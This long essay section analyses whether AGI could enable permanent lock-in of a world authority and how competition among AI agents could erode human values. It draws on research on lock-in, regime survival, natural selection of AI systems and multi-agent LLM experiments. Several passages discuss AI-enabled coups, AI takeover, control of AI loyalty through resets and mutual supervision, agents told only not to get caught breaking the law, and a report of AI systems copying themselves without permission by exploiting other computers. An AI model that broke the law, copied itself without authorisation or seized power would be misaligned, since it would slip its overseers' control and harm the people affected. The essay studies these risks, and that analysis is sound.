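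*AGI and Lock-in* gives the fullest explanation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examined why past states failed to stay stable and whether the same causes would still operate after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would do it.

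### Four ways rulers have lost power

*Foreign intervention* ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec Empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in 2008 that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously "richer and happier".

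A state that covered the whole world would have no neighbours to fear or envy. By Caplan's reasoning, its officials could keep believing in their system however badly it performed, because they would have nothing to compare it with. MacAskill adds in his Forethought essay that even a world government without a dictator would lose this pressure from other states to change.

AI might make a world authority easier to establish, though it would not eliminate foreign rivals by itself. Governments that disagree often cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that such governments could jointly design AI systems whose goals match the agreement's terms, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

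*Ageing and death* force every authoritarian regime to change rulers, and the new ruler may want something different. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because a dictator whose generals overthrow him at 50 gains nothing from being able to live to 200. An end to ageing would mainly help rulers who had already dealt with the other threats to their power.

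An AI ruler would not age, and stored copies would protect it from accidents and assassins. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might not be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people have partly selfish goals, so copies of one person may fight each other. They expect purpose-built AI systems to serve a ruler more reliably.

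*Technological and social change* can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. New technology would stop having this effect if society one day invented everything important it could. The effect might stop mattering well before then, because a new technology can only overturn a ruling group if it gives some weaker group a big enough advantage. Finnveden and colleagues find that implausible once one coalition is dominant and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes.

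They describe one kind of authority that new technology could still undermine. An institution might aim to stay in power, obey a human population, and leave that population's beliefs alone. If new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these aims. Scrupulous authorities should therefore be easier to remove than unscrupulous ones. This gives advocates of coordination some reassurance, but it doesn't do much to address the concerns of decentralists, who are worried about unscrupulous rulers.

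*Internal rebellion* succeeds when people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, turn against it or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat them. If AI systems loyal to the regime did the work of soldiers, police and officials, nobody would be in a position to mutiny. If those systems also vastly outnumbered everyone else, an uprising would have no chance. MacAskill expects the regime to design most of its subjects to approve of it, in which case they might not want to rebel.

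Advanced AI makes the most difference here. A dictator today needs many thousands of people to carry out his orders, and each of them can refuse. The same dependence makes power hard to seize, because plotters normally have to win over part of the army and the civil service, or at least persuade them not to interfere. If AI systems already did the work of soldiers and officials and were controlled by a few people, they would need hardly any accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger.

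An agency that kept the most capable AI systems for itself while restricting everyone else's would be a tempting target for such a coup, even if its founders were honest. But a coup could also start in a company or an army, so leaving AI development unregulated does not remove the risk.

### How loyal would the systems be?

All of this depends on AI systems that reliably want what the authority wants. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they argue that a dominant authority would face an easier version of the problem than today's AI companies do. It would need only systems of about human ability, and it could check them with slow, wasteful methods because it could forbid anyone to build faster rivals. Its systems would not have to share its values exactly, either, since founders might accept a close match if the alternative were to hand power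 to successive generations who might see things differently.

The systems would also have to stay loyal while they learned about a changing world, but learning might shift their values. The paper suggests that the authority could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, have some of them supervise others, and refer hard decisions to a fresh copy of the original. As a last resort, it could forbid the kinds of thinking that cause trouble, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

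The authors consider this the least certain part of their case. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit they lack arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift." Over a long enough period, a source they missed could decide whether the authority survives.

### When each term in power buys a longer one

An authority would not need all these protections on its first day if it could reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to secure 40 more.

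Finnveden and colleagues describe much the same process and explain why it might be easy to start. The founders could spread the investment over centuries, improving their technology as they went, and would not have to agree first on what to make permanent. They might begin only because they wanted to live out their natural lives. AI that thinks much faster than people could bring many wars and upheavals within one human lifetime, so even surviving that long might require a state far more stable than any in the past. The rulers could then extend its life with little further investment.

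Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an authority has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first term and that the chance halves each term. It survives the first term with probability 0.9, the second with 0.95, the third with 0.975, and so on. The chance of surviving every term is the product of these numbers:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The authority therefore has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. More than half of its risk of falling comes in the first term. If it is still in power after four terms, the chance that it will ever fall is only about 1 per cent.

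If the risk stays at 10 per cent a term, the chance of survival is 35 per cent after 10 terms and less than 1 per cent after 44, and it keeps falling towards zero.

An authority can last for ever only if its risk of losing power falls fast enough. As long as it is never certain to lose power in any one term, it has some chance of lasting for ever if and only if the risks of all its terms add up to a finite total. In the first example, they add up to 20 per cent. The table compares that example with three others, all with invented numbers.

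| Chance of losing power | In power after 10 terms | After 100 terms | After 1,000 terms | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every term | 35% | less than 0.01% | practically none | none |
| 10%, then halving each term | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 74% | 59% | 47% | none |
| 10%, halving each term but never below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 30% | none |

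The last row shows why an unforeseen source of drift could matter so much. An authority may remove nearly every danger to itself and still be certain to fall one day because of one small risk it cannot remove.

This may be little comfort to the people living under the authority. Terms also get longer in MacAskill's example. If each lasts twice as long as the one before, the seventeenth ends 1.3 million years after the start. Even if the authority's chance of falling stayed at 10 per cent a term, it would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving that long. It would certainly fall eventually, but perhaps only after everything people now care about had gone.

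### How long states and autocracies have lasted

A central authority reaches escape velocity only if its risk of losing power falls as it ages. In past states, that risk mostly rose with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. Biologists and engineers use this method to study how the risk of death or breakdown changes with age.

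The team built a database of 324 states, which the website Resilience dates from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and also used a separate database of 291 polities. The two gave similar results. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much past 100. A few states lasted for millennia, though Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted at most about 300 years.

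A premodern state that had survived its first century was at greater risk of ending than a new one. Conquest, coups, droughts and earthquakes ended states, but Scheffer and colleagues suspect that the older ones had already become weaker, perhaps because of growing complexity or institutions that enriched a few at everyone else's expense. Even if that risk stopped rising with age, it would still end every state eventually.

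These findings count against the idea that power naturally entrenches itself. They are weaker evidence about an authority run by AI, because every state in the sample had mortal rulers and nearly all had neighbours. They also cover the ends of states, not recoveries, though the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge described plans to record in the database whether each state ended in collapse, transformation, conquest or a change of dynasty.

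*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) separates the end of a regime from a country's recovery from autocracy. It catalogues the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and defines a regime by the rules that determine which group supplies leaders and who influences policy. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same group, so the regime continued. The Iranian revolution of 1979 ended one autocratic regime and started another.

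For each autocracy that ended, coders recorded the date, the death toll, and whether the regime fell through an election, a coup, an uprising, an insurgency, an invasion or a rule change by the elite. They separately recorded whether a democracy or another autocracy replaced it.

Military regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of ending in any year, and monarchies about 2 per cent. If those rates held steady, half of the military regimes would end within 5 years and half of the monarchies within 34. The average leader lasted about seven years, half as long as the average regime.

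Autocracy often survived the loss of a dictator. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Geddes and colleagues calculate that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the recovery rate. If the average regime lasts about 14 years, about 7 per cent of regimes end each year. If a little under half of those endings bring democracy, the recovery rate is about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, half of all autocracies would become democracies within 23 years, and about 5 per cent would still be autocratic after a century. The estimate treats democracy as the acceptable outcome, ignores democracies that later fail, and assumes that the rate is the same at every age. Even so, it suggests that AI would have to make the recovery rate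 roughly 300,000 times lower for an authority to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

When personalist dictatorships break down, they are less likely than others to become democracies. Geddes and colleagues call a regime *personalist* if one man controls policy and appointments, with no strong party or united officer corps to restrain him. Regimes brought down by force or violence are also less likely to become democracies.

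Personalist dictators also have more to fear from losing power. After they fell, 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in regimes run by a dominant party. Former dictators fare better under a democracy than under a new autocracy, but even when democracy followed, only 36 per cent of personalist leaders escaped all three. A ruler with an automated army would probably be a personalist dictator. He would have an unusually strong reason never to retire, and no officers could force him out.

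The 3 per cent recovery rate comes from regimes that depended on people, so it does not show that an authority relying on AI would soon lose power. Loyal AI forces would directly obstruct coups, uprisings and insurgencies, and a world state would have no foreign invaders. Recovery through elections or rule changes would still be possible, but only if the rulers allowed it. The data show how strong these causes of recovery have been in the past, but not how many of them AI could remove.

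### Would a world government rot?

The economist Robin Hanson suggests that a central authority could also fail by decaying. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that some systems, such as biospheres and competitive industries, keep growing and improving, while others decay. He does not claim to know which kind a world government would be, but several of his examples are discouraging.

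Large computer programs are the clearest case of a system becoming tangled and harder to change. Programmers add features and adapt the program to new machines, usually haphazardly, until parts that used to be separate depend on each other and every further change is harder. Reorganizing the code helps for a while, but people almost always end up writing a new program from scratch. Legal systems also become more tangled and harder to change, although the emperor Justinian managed to simplify Roman law, and Napoleon later adapted and spread Justinian's code. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and then fall.

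These analogies are better evidence that a world government would decay than that anyone could get rid of it. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of closing does not seem to depend on its age, so a firm can become sluggish without becoming more likely to close. In most of his cases, the replacement also comes from outside, as when somebody writes a new program, a competitor takes an old firm's customers, or a neighbour takes an empire's land. A world government would have nothing outside it that could replace it, at least until people settle other planets.

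Decay might lead to recovery if it loosened the government's hold on its provinces and they began to govern themselves. It might also lead to collapse. Hanson calls global governance a single point of failure, and a worldwide collapse would leave no healthy country to send help. A weak government with no rivals could also govern badly for a very long time.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that a world government of any existing kind probably would not last long, because such governments become less competent and less accountable as they grow. He worries more about a better kind, such as futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents might be quite effective at stopping rivals,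 even as the culture decayed and humanity dwindled "comfortably toward extinction".

Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that bad government may have been useful because weak governments left many things to competition, which made cultures adapt. A stronger government could do without competition for longer, so its mistakes could accumulate. The post also expresses hope that futarchy could reverse cultural decline if people gave it the right goals. On this view, a competent authority would be harder to remove whatever its goals were.

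AI administrators might prevent some kinds of rot. They could continually simplify laws and software, test each change before making it, and reverse any that failed. But they would themselves be large software systems in a changing world, and Hanson's evidence of rot is strongest for such systems. He wonders whether keeping a government very simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot, but there has never been a world government on which to test this.

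An authority that could not adapt to change without decaying could try to prevent change instead. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. If nobody invented anything and nobody's way of life changed, the government would seldom need new laws or software. This would stop the decay that might have brought the government down, without making its subjects any freer.

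### The missing precedent

Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden and colleagues start by assuming a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic dominance, and then explain how it could stay in power. No such institution has ever existed. Goldstein and Salib think the important question is how one could arise, and they see no obvious way for that to happen if AGI is invented in liberal democracies. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from gaining so much power.

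They also doubt that the world's powers would agree to create a permanent central authority. A liberal system offers its members assurance that nobody will take over permanently, so it is unclear why many of them would agree to give that up. Contracts, laws and elections already let people commit themselves for different lengths of time, so parties who want an enforceable bargain do not obviously need one that lasts for millions of years.

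The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence against permanent lock-in than it may seem because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, a world government has not been technically possible for very long. A single success could also be enough. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, thinks that even a few years under a government that wanted lock-in could make it permanent.

Karnofsky and MacAskill both describe a route to central authority that needs no agreement. Karnofsky thinks that if AI sped up research enormously, a lead of a few months in building it could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. MacAskill expects that one country or alliance would probably become far more powerful than the rest. These are forecasts, and AI might never give anyone such a lead, but they counter the claim that there is no obvious route. The safeguards of liberal democracy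 would not help if the leading country were not a democracy, and even in a democracy they protect citizens better than foreigners.

An authority could become permanent without ruling the world. MacAskill points out that a country could entrench its regime at home and keep its share of world power indefinitely if territory remained much easier to defend than to conquer. Karnofsky suggests that rival powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone. Neither case requires a fully dominant institution, and the loss would probably be smaller because people elsewhere could still live under other systems. Goldstein and Salib's objection therefore has some force even where it fails, since it gives reason to expect lock-in to be less harmful as well as less likely.

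One objection to the risk of central lock-in is that free societies would have little reason to accept a permanent concentration of power. Fear of AI could give them one, so the objection is weakest when the central authority is an inspectorate created to control AI development. Still, the power to stop a training run falls far short of military and economic dominance. An inspectorate becomes a plausible route to lock-in only if it acquires its own AI forces or controls the systems that everyone else's security depends on.

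Goldstein and Salib also question whether a ruler could rely on his AI agents, which may have goals of their own. Poor agents might want a share of the wealth as badly as poor people do. Cheaper and more powerful weapons might also give rulers more to fear from ordinary citizens. This threat from citizens is a real possibility, but an authority would watch for it. Finnveden and colleagues think the authority might need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

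If AI systems cannot be kept loyal, they could bring a ruler down, but it is doubtful that this would free his subjects. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI control of the world to be more likely than a return to ordinary politics.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that permanent values would matter much. Markets can serve even selfish and unethical people well, so a society might flourish without further moral progress. They acknowledge that this depends on counting welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, and that lock-in would be more worrying if art, pleasure or friendship mattered in themselves. The argument also depends on working markets and elections, so it doesn't apply to an authority that has abolished them.

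Decentralists have therefore shown how the recovery rate could fall towards zero, but not that it would. The most useful evidence would be how often rulers lose power after AI has taken over most of their armies, police forces and civil services. Suppose ten autocracies automated those services. At the past rate of about 7 per cent a year, roughly five should fall within ten years. If five did, the human obedience that AI replaces would turn out to matter less than decentralists think. The chance of none falling at the old rate would be less than one in a thousand, assuming their fates were independent.

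A world authority would have no foreign rivals, unlike the ten autocracies, so it might be more durable than any of them. The evidence would also come late. In the example where the risk of removal halves each term, more than half of the total chance of removing the authority has passed by the end of the first term.

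## How could competition change values permanently?

Coordination advocates fear a process that nobody directs and that most of the people it affects might dislike, so they have to explain why it would continue anyway and why its results would last. Bostrom concentrated on the first question in 2004, and Assadi has since given two answers to the second.

### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

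Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. He thought this record proved little. Suppose life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before anyone there could think about its prospects. Everyone who did think about them would live on one of the remaining planets and see a past in which evolution had gone well.

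He starts with the possibility that the minds that compete best are not the ones people value. In the future he called "The Mindless Outsourcers", agents would gradually hand over their mental functions. Someone who needs arithmetic only for the accounts can hire an arithmetic module for an hour. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so more and more of them conform. Anyone who still does their own sums and makes their own decisions, like someone who knits their own cardigans, gradually falls behind people who buy these services. Eventually there may be no work left that suits a complete, human-like mind.

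Bostrom assumed this outcome without showing that it was likely. He accepted that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module fitted to it. If so, human-sized minds could remain the most efficient. The milder version, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", assumes only that constant drudgery earns more than a life that includes art, friendship or play.

The pleasures people enjoy today are weak evidence against this, because human desires have not yet adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly, but hardly any men do. Bostrom expected that if technology and society stopped changing, people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of birth control. Women in the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects contraception, had nine children on average.

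Art and play might survive if they helped agents to compete. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and a good joke may show that its teller has a good mind. Bostrom could not rule this out, but he doubted it, because software that copies itself has no mates to attract and an auditor could inspect its abilities directly. Some extravagant displays are also not worth having, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great wealth. Bostrom's argument requires that the things people value put them at a disadvantage in competition, and he said there was no strong reason to assume this or to reject it.

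Agents who live richly might lose the competition by dying out, or they might survive but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. If they survived, someone would still hold the old values, which would matter to any later attempt to restore those values. But Bostrom doubted that property rights would protect these agents forever. More powerful agents might take their property by force or persuade governments to pass laws against their interests.

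### Why local remedies might fail

Bostrom thought that preventing driven agents from appearing might require a completely static society, because even exactly copied minds would change as they learn. A static society would still include the driven people already alive, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove them.

The alternative is to change which activities are profitable, for example with taxes and subsidies. A free market might not do this even if nearly everyone wanted the result. If a million people would like joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

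Selection among countries would put any country that imposed such taxes alone at a disadvantage, unless the taxes made it more productive. The prospect of falling behind could be enough to make a government drop its protections before anyone overtook it. For this reason Bostrom thought that only a singleton could keep such protections.

The argument for a singleton assumes that a country that falls behind economically eventually loses the freedom to live as it likes. Under defence dominance that assumption would fail, because a poor country could hold its land against a rich one. Bostrom himself also suggested that in a general war over resources, agents who could permanently and verifiably commit to an alliance might trade their support for a guarantee of safety. Some agents who live richly could then end up on the winning side and keep their way of life for good. The victorious alliance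 would be a singleton, though, and he considered this a wasteful and risky way to create one.

### Two ways the change could last

In Assadi's first route to permanence, competition settles on a winning set of practices that nothing later displaces. Rapid invention prevents this today because it can change which practices give an advantage before selection has finished. Many practices that seem disadvantageous therefore survive. For example, many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could make their economies more competitive. If invention slowed, selection would have time to remove such practices.

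Prosperity also protects values from competition. Assadi, citing Hanson, suggests that the modern era of rising incomes may be brief. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then push it down to subsistence. People would have little to spend on anything but survival. Both parts of this argument are forecasts. Technology might never stop changing, and future populations might limit their own numbers.

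The second route works even if invention never stops, because whoever ends the competition will already hold the values it has produced. A new technology could upset a competitive equilibrium by changing which strategies succeed, but it would not restore the old values in people who no longer want them. The second route is therefore the greater worry for anyone who plans to let competition continue and coordinate later.

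### A lower bound and its weak point

Assadi names three conditions that might each prevent an evolutionary future, a future almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same. Under defence dominance, each community could ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders may be an example. They kept foraging after farmers had taken most of the good land on the continents, at first because no farmers could cross the ocean to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way.

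If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defence dominance, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not argue for particular estimates. If each of the three terms were 0.7, an invented figure, the product would be 0.343, or about one in three. Three equal estimates would each have to be below about 0.37 for the product to fall under 5 per cent. He also suggests adjusting for the chance that human extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance were 20 per cent, another invented figure, the 0.343 would fall to about 0.27.

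The formula treats drift as certain when all three conditions are missing, which is doubtful. The values people care about might not put their holders at a disadvantage in competition, and might even help them. A modest agreement could also ban a few of the most destructive kinds of agent without controlling everything else. If drift had only a 50% chance of happening when all three conditions were missing, this path would contribute 0.17 instead of 0.34.

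The total would be higher if it included other possibilities, such as a world government that lets competition continue or one that forms only after competition has changed people's values. The calculation is more useful for finding out which of the three conditions an optimist is relying on than as an estimate.

### How quickly a small disadvantage adds up

In the invented population described earlier, driven agents rose from 1 to 99 per cent in 97 rounds because they multiplied 1.1 times as fast as the rest. If the rivals of some value multiply 1 + *s* times as fast as its holders, they make the same rise in ln(9,801) / ln(1 + *s*) generations, or roughly 9.2/*s* when *s* is small. During that rise, the ratio of rivals to holders grows by a factor of 9,801, from 1/99 to 99. The disadvantages in the table are invented.

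| Disadvantage per generation | Generations to fall from 99% to 1% | At 25 years each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 2,400 years | 14 weeks |
| 1% | 920 | 23,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 230,000 years | 25 years |
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 2.3 million years | 250 years |

The smaller disadvantages would be hard to detect in human history. Over the roughly 200 generations of recorded history, a 0.1 per cent disadvantage would reduce a value's share only from 99 to 98.8 per cent. A value could therefore last for thousands of years among humans and still be lost quickly among digital minds.

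However, one generation a day may be too fast. A company can copy a model in moments, but it may need months to learn which version earns more, and selection can act on a difference only once it affects someone's decisions. With a generation every three months, a 1 per cent disadvantage would take 230 years to have the same effect. The table also assumes that the disadvantage stays constant, but changes in law, fashion or technology could remove or reverse it.

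### The version about AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armies build. He points out that selection doesn't require literal reproduction. If developers reuse a successful system's design or training data, its traits carry over to the next system. Web browsers changed this way. Google Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and video support, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer for a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

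In Hendrycks's example of how a value might disappear, one company orders its agents never to break the law, while another only tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes profit from them, so other companies copy its agents. He calls this behaviour *selfish* because it spreads an agent's own design at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. He thinks the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones. But companies whose agents break the law also risk fines and lost customers, so which agents spread depends partly on how well courts and buyers detect misconduct.

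He bases the general argument on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* measures the trait, such as how scrupulous an agent is, *w* is the number of successors an agent has, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an agent and its successors. Bars denote averages. The first term is selection, which is negative if scrupulous agents have fewer successors. The second is change during copying or redesign. The direction in which values change depends on both terms. If developers made each new model sufficiently more scrupulous than the last, the average would rise even while the market favoured less scrupulous agents.

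In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend a similar warning against criticism from the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. They distinguish settings where people choose which systems to copy, as animal breeders do, from open "ecosystems" where systems spread by themselves. They argue that even selection by people can fail, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare disasters. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they say evolution did not produce this ability.

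They also appeal to the precautionary principle, but that doesn't settle the matter if limits could also cause irreversible harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more practical suggestion that regulators measure how capable a deployed system is of evolving before deciding whether to restrict it.

### Selection in experiments

Researchers have begun to test selection on small populations of AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

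In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, mistakes cost nothing but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or how well they were doing.

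Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined mistakes, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for tokens. The second market rewarded brevity and never penalized accuracy, but agents that wrote out less of their working got more sums wrong. Its surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

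In a control version, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise could have been chance, but it might mean that rewording tends to make prompts more thorough. If so, selection in the token market outweighed an opposing effect from rewording, which the second term in the Price equation represents.

The experiment supports the claim that a market can eliminate a trait it does not reward. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose a known trade-off, and the buyers in their token market paid for wrong answers. Buyers who checked the answers would have favoured accurate agents, as happened in the other market. Also, only the instructions evolved, while the underlying model stayed the same.

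Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied a trait closer to a value. They asked three language models to write strategies for games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations, in which users tended to copy the choices of higher earners.

In the *public goods* game, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the *collective risk* game, at least half the players must contribute to avert a disaster. In the *common resource* game, players harvest a resource that regrows only if enough of them hold back. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with welfare scaled from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

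| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributors lose more in the larger group. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also help cooperation because some happen to contain only public-spirited players, who do so well that others imitate them. They treat the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast. The players were anonymous and could not communicate or build reputations, and the researchers suggest removing such limits to protect cooperation. This would not necessarily require a singleton.

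Punishment may also favor cooperation. In one set-up from *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), uncooperative agents took over by the second round when the experimenters let the model decide how severe punishment should be. In another, cooperative agents displaced them after the experimenters set a heavy penalty. The outcome can also depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation increased over ten generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among agents using GPT-4o.

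An experiment's design can also make a change permanent. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), successful players replace unsuccessful ones, and a type that dies out can never return. One illustrative run began with a group that included eight aggressive and two cooperative players. After 29 rounds, only aggressive players remained, so the group could no longer change. The users that Willis and colleagues simulated occasionally switched at random, so no type disappeared for good.

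None of these experiments measures how much a value disadvantages its holders in a real market, which determines how quickly their share would shrink. Companies could estimate this from sales. Suppose, to use invented figures, that agents that refuse to mislead customers fell from 60 to 50 per cent of all agents in use over ten product cycles. Their rivals would have grown about 4 per cent faster per cycle. At that rate, the agents that refuse to mislead customers would fall from 99 to 1 per cent in about 230 cycles. The companies would also have to check that customers had not switched for another reason, such as price.

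### Gradual disempowerment and redistribution

Human values could lose influence even if nobody's values changed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues called this *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. According to Goldstein and Salib, who criticize the argument, the process begins when AI systems outperform people at most tasks and employers stop needing human workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little reason to represent its citizens, and markets increasingly serve the AI systems that control a growing share of the world's resources. Redistribution might keep people alive without restoring their influence.

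Goldstein and Salib reply that voters who lost their jobs would demand a large share of the new wealth. If they received it, they would remain the economy's main customers, and companies would still have to make what people wanted even if AI systems did nearly all the work. Goldstein and Salib also think wages might not collapse, because people might still find well-paid work if AI labour were scarce and needed for more valuable tasks.

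They think the claim about taxes misapplies research on oil states. That research concerns governments that live on income from abroad, which only a few citizens help to collect. A government that taxed AI companies at home would depend on their owners, who could refuse to pay or stop production. If a single company owned all the AI systems, the majority could vote to take its wealth or regulate it heavily. Norway has great oil wealth, and its government still responds to voters.

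This is a good answer for a single secure democracy. But Goldstein and Salib accept that seizing an AI company's wealth would slow growth, and Bostrom expects selection among countries to begin with differences in growth. Suppose two countries start with equal output. One spends heavily on its citizens and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other reinvests almost everything and grows by 6 per cent. At these invented rates, the first country would produce only about 5 per cent of their combined output after a century.

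Its own output would still have grown 19-fold, so its citizens might be very well off. The danger to their way of life would depend on whether the other country could and would take what they had. Redistribution can therefore protect human influence within a country, but the country may also need defence dominance or an agreement with its rivals.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that competition could improve values. People who try to persuade others must expose themselves to arguments that might change their own minds. Goldstein and Salib say this should lead to moral progress if open debate tends to favour true beliefs. Coordination advocates doubt that it does, because a belief can also spread by being catchy or useful to powerful people.

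### Agents who wait

Another reply is that competition doesn't have to change anyone's values, even if it never stops. Assadi credits this argument to Carl Shulman and says Paul Christiano later developed it. An agent that values art doesn't have to spend anything on art now. It can work, save and copy itself as much as an agent that cares only about growth, then turn to art once no rival can threaten it. Until then the two agents behave the same way, so selection favours neither.

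The plan works only if a safe period eventually arrives, perhaps through defence dominance. Agents must also be willing to give up present enjoyment for benefits in the distant future, and Assadi is uncertain that they would be. One reason for optimism, from Goldstein and Salib, is that agents who expect to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to plan that far ahead. But until the safe period arrived, a world of patient agents would look much like one in which everybody works and nobody has any fun. If safety came only when the expanding universe had separated the galaxies, the wait would last tens of billions of years.

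Assadi draws on Hanson's work to describe a more serious difficulty. In a population spreading through space, goals that don't help agents spread might gradually disappear, much as whales lost their feet. The remaining agents would mainly want to reproduce and claim more territory.

A patient agent could lose its love of art because it would not act on that value while it waits, so competition would not penalize copies that had lost it. At an invented loss rate of one copy in a thousand per generation, only about 40 per cent of the population would still have the value after 920 generations. It could disappear faster if it came with a habit that put copies at a disadvantage, just as accuracy disappeared in the token market because it came with long answers. Exact copying would prevent the gradual loss, so the patient strategy may work for AI systems even if it would fail for people.

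## Can values lost to competition be restored?

Evolutionary value drift continues unless somebody notices that a value is disappearing, still wants it back, and has the power to restore it.

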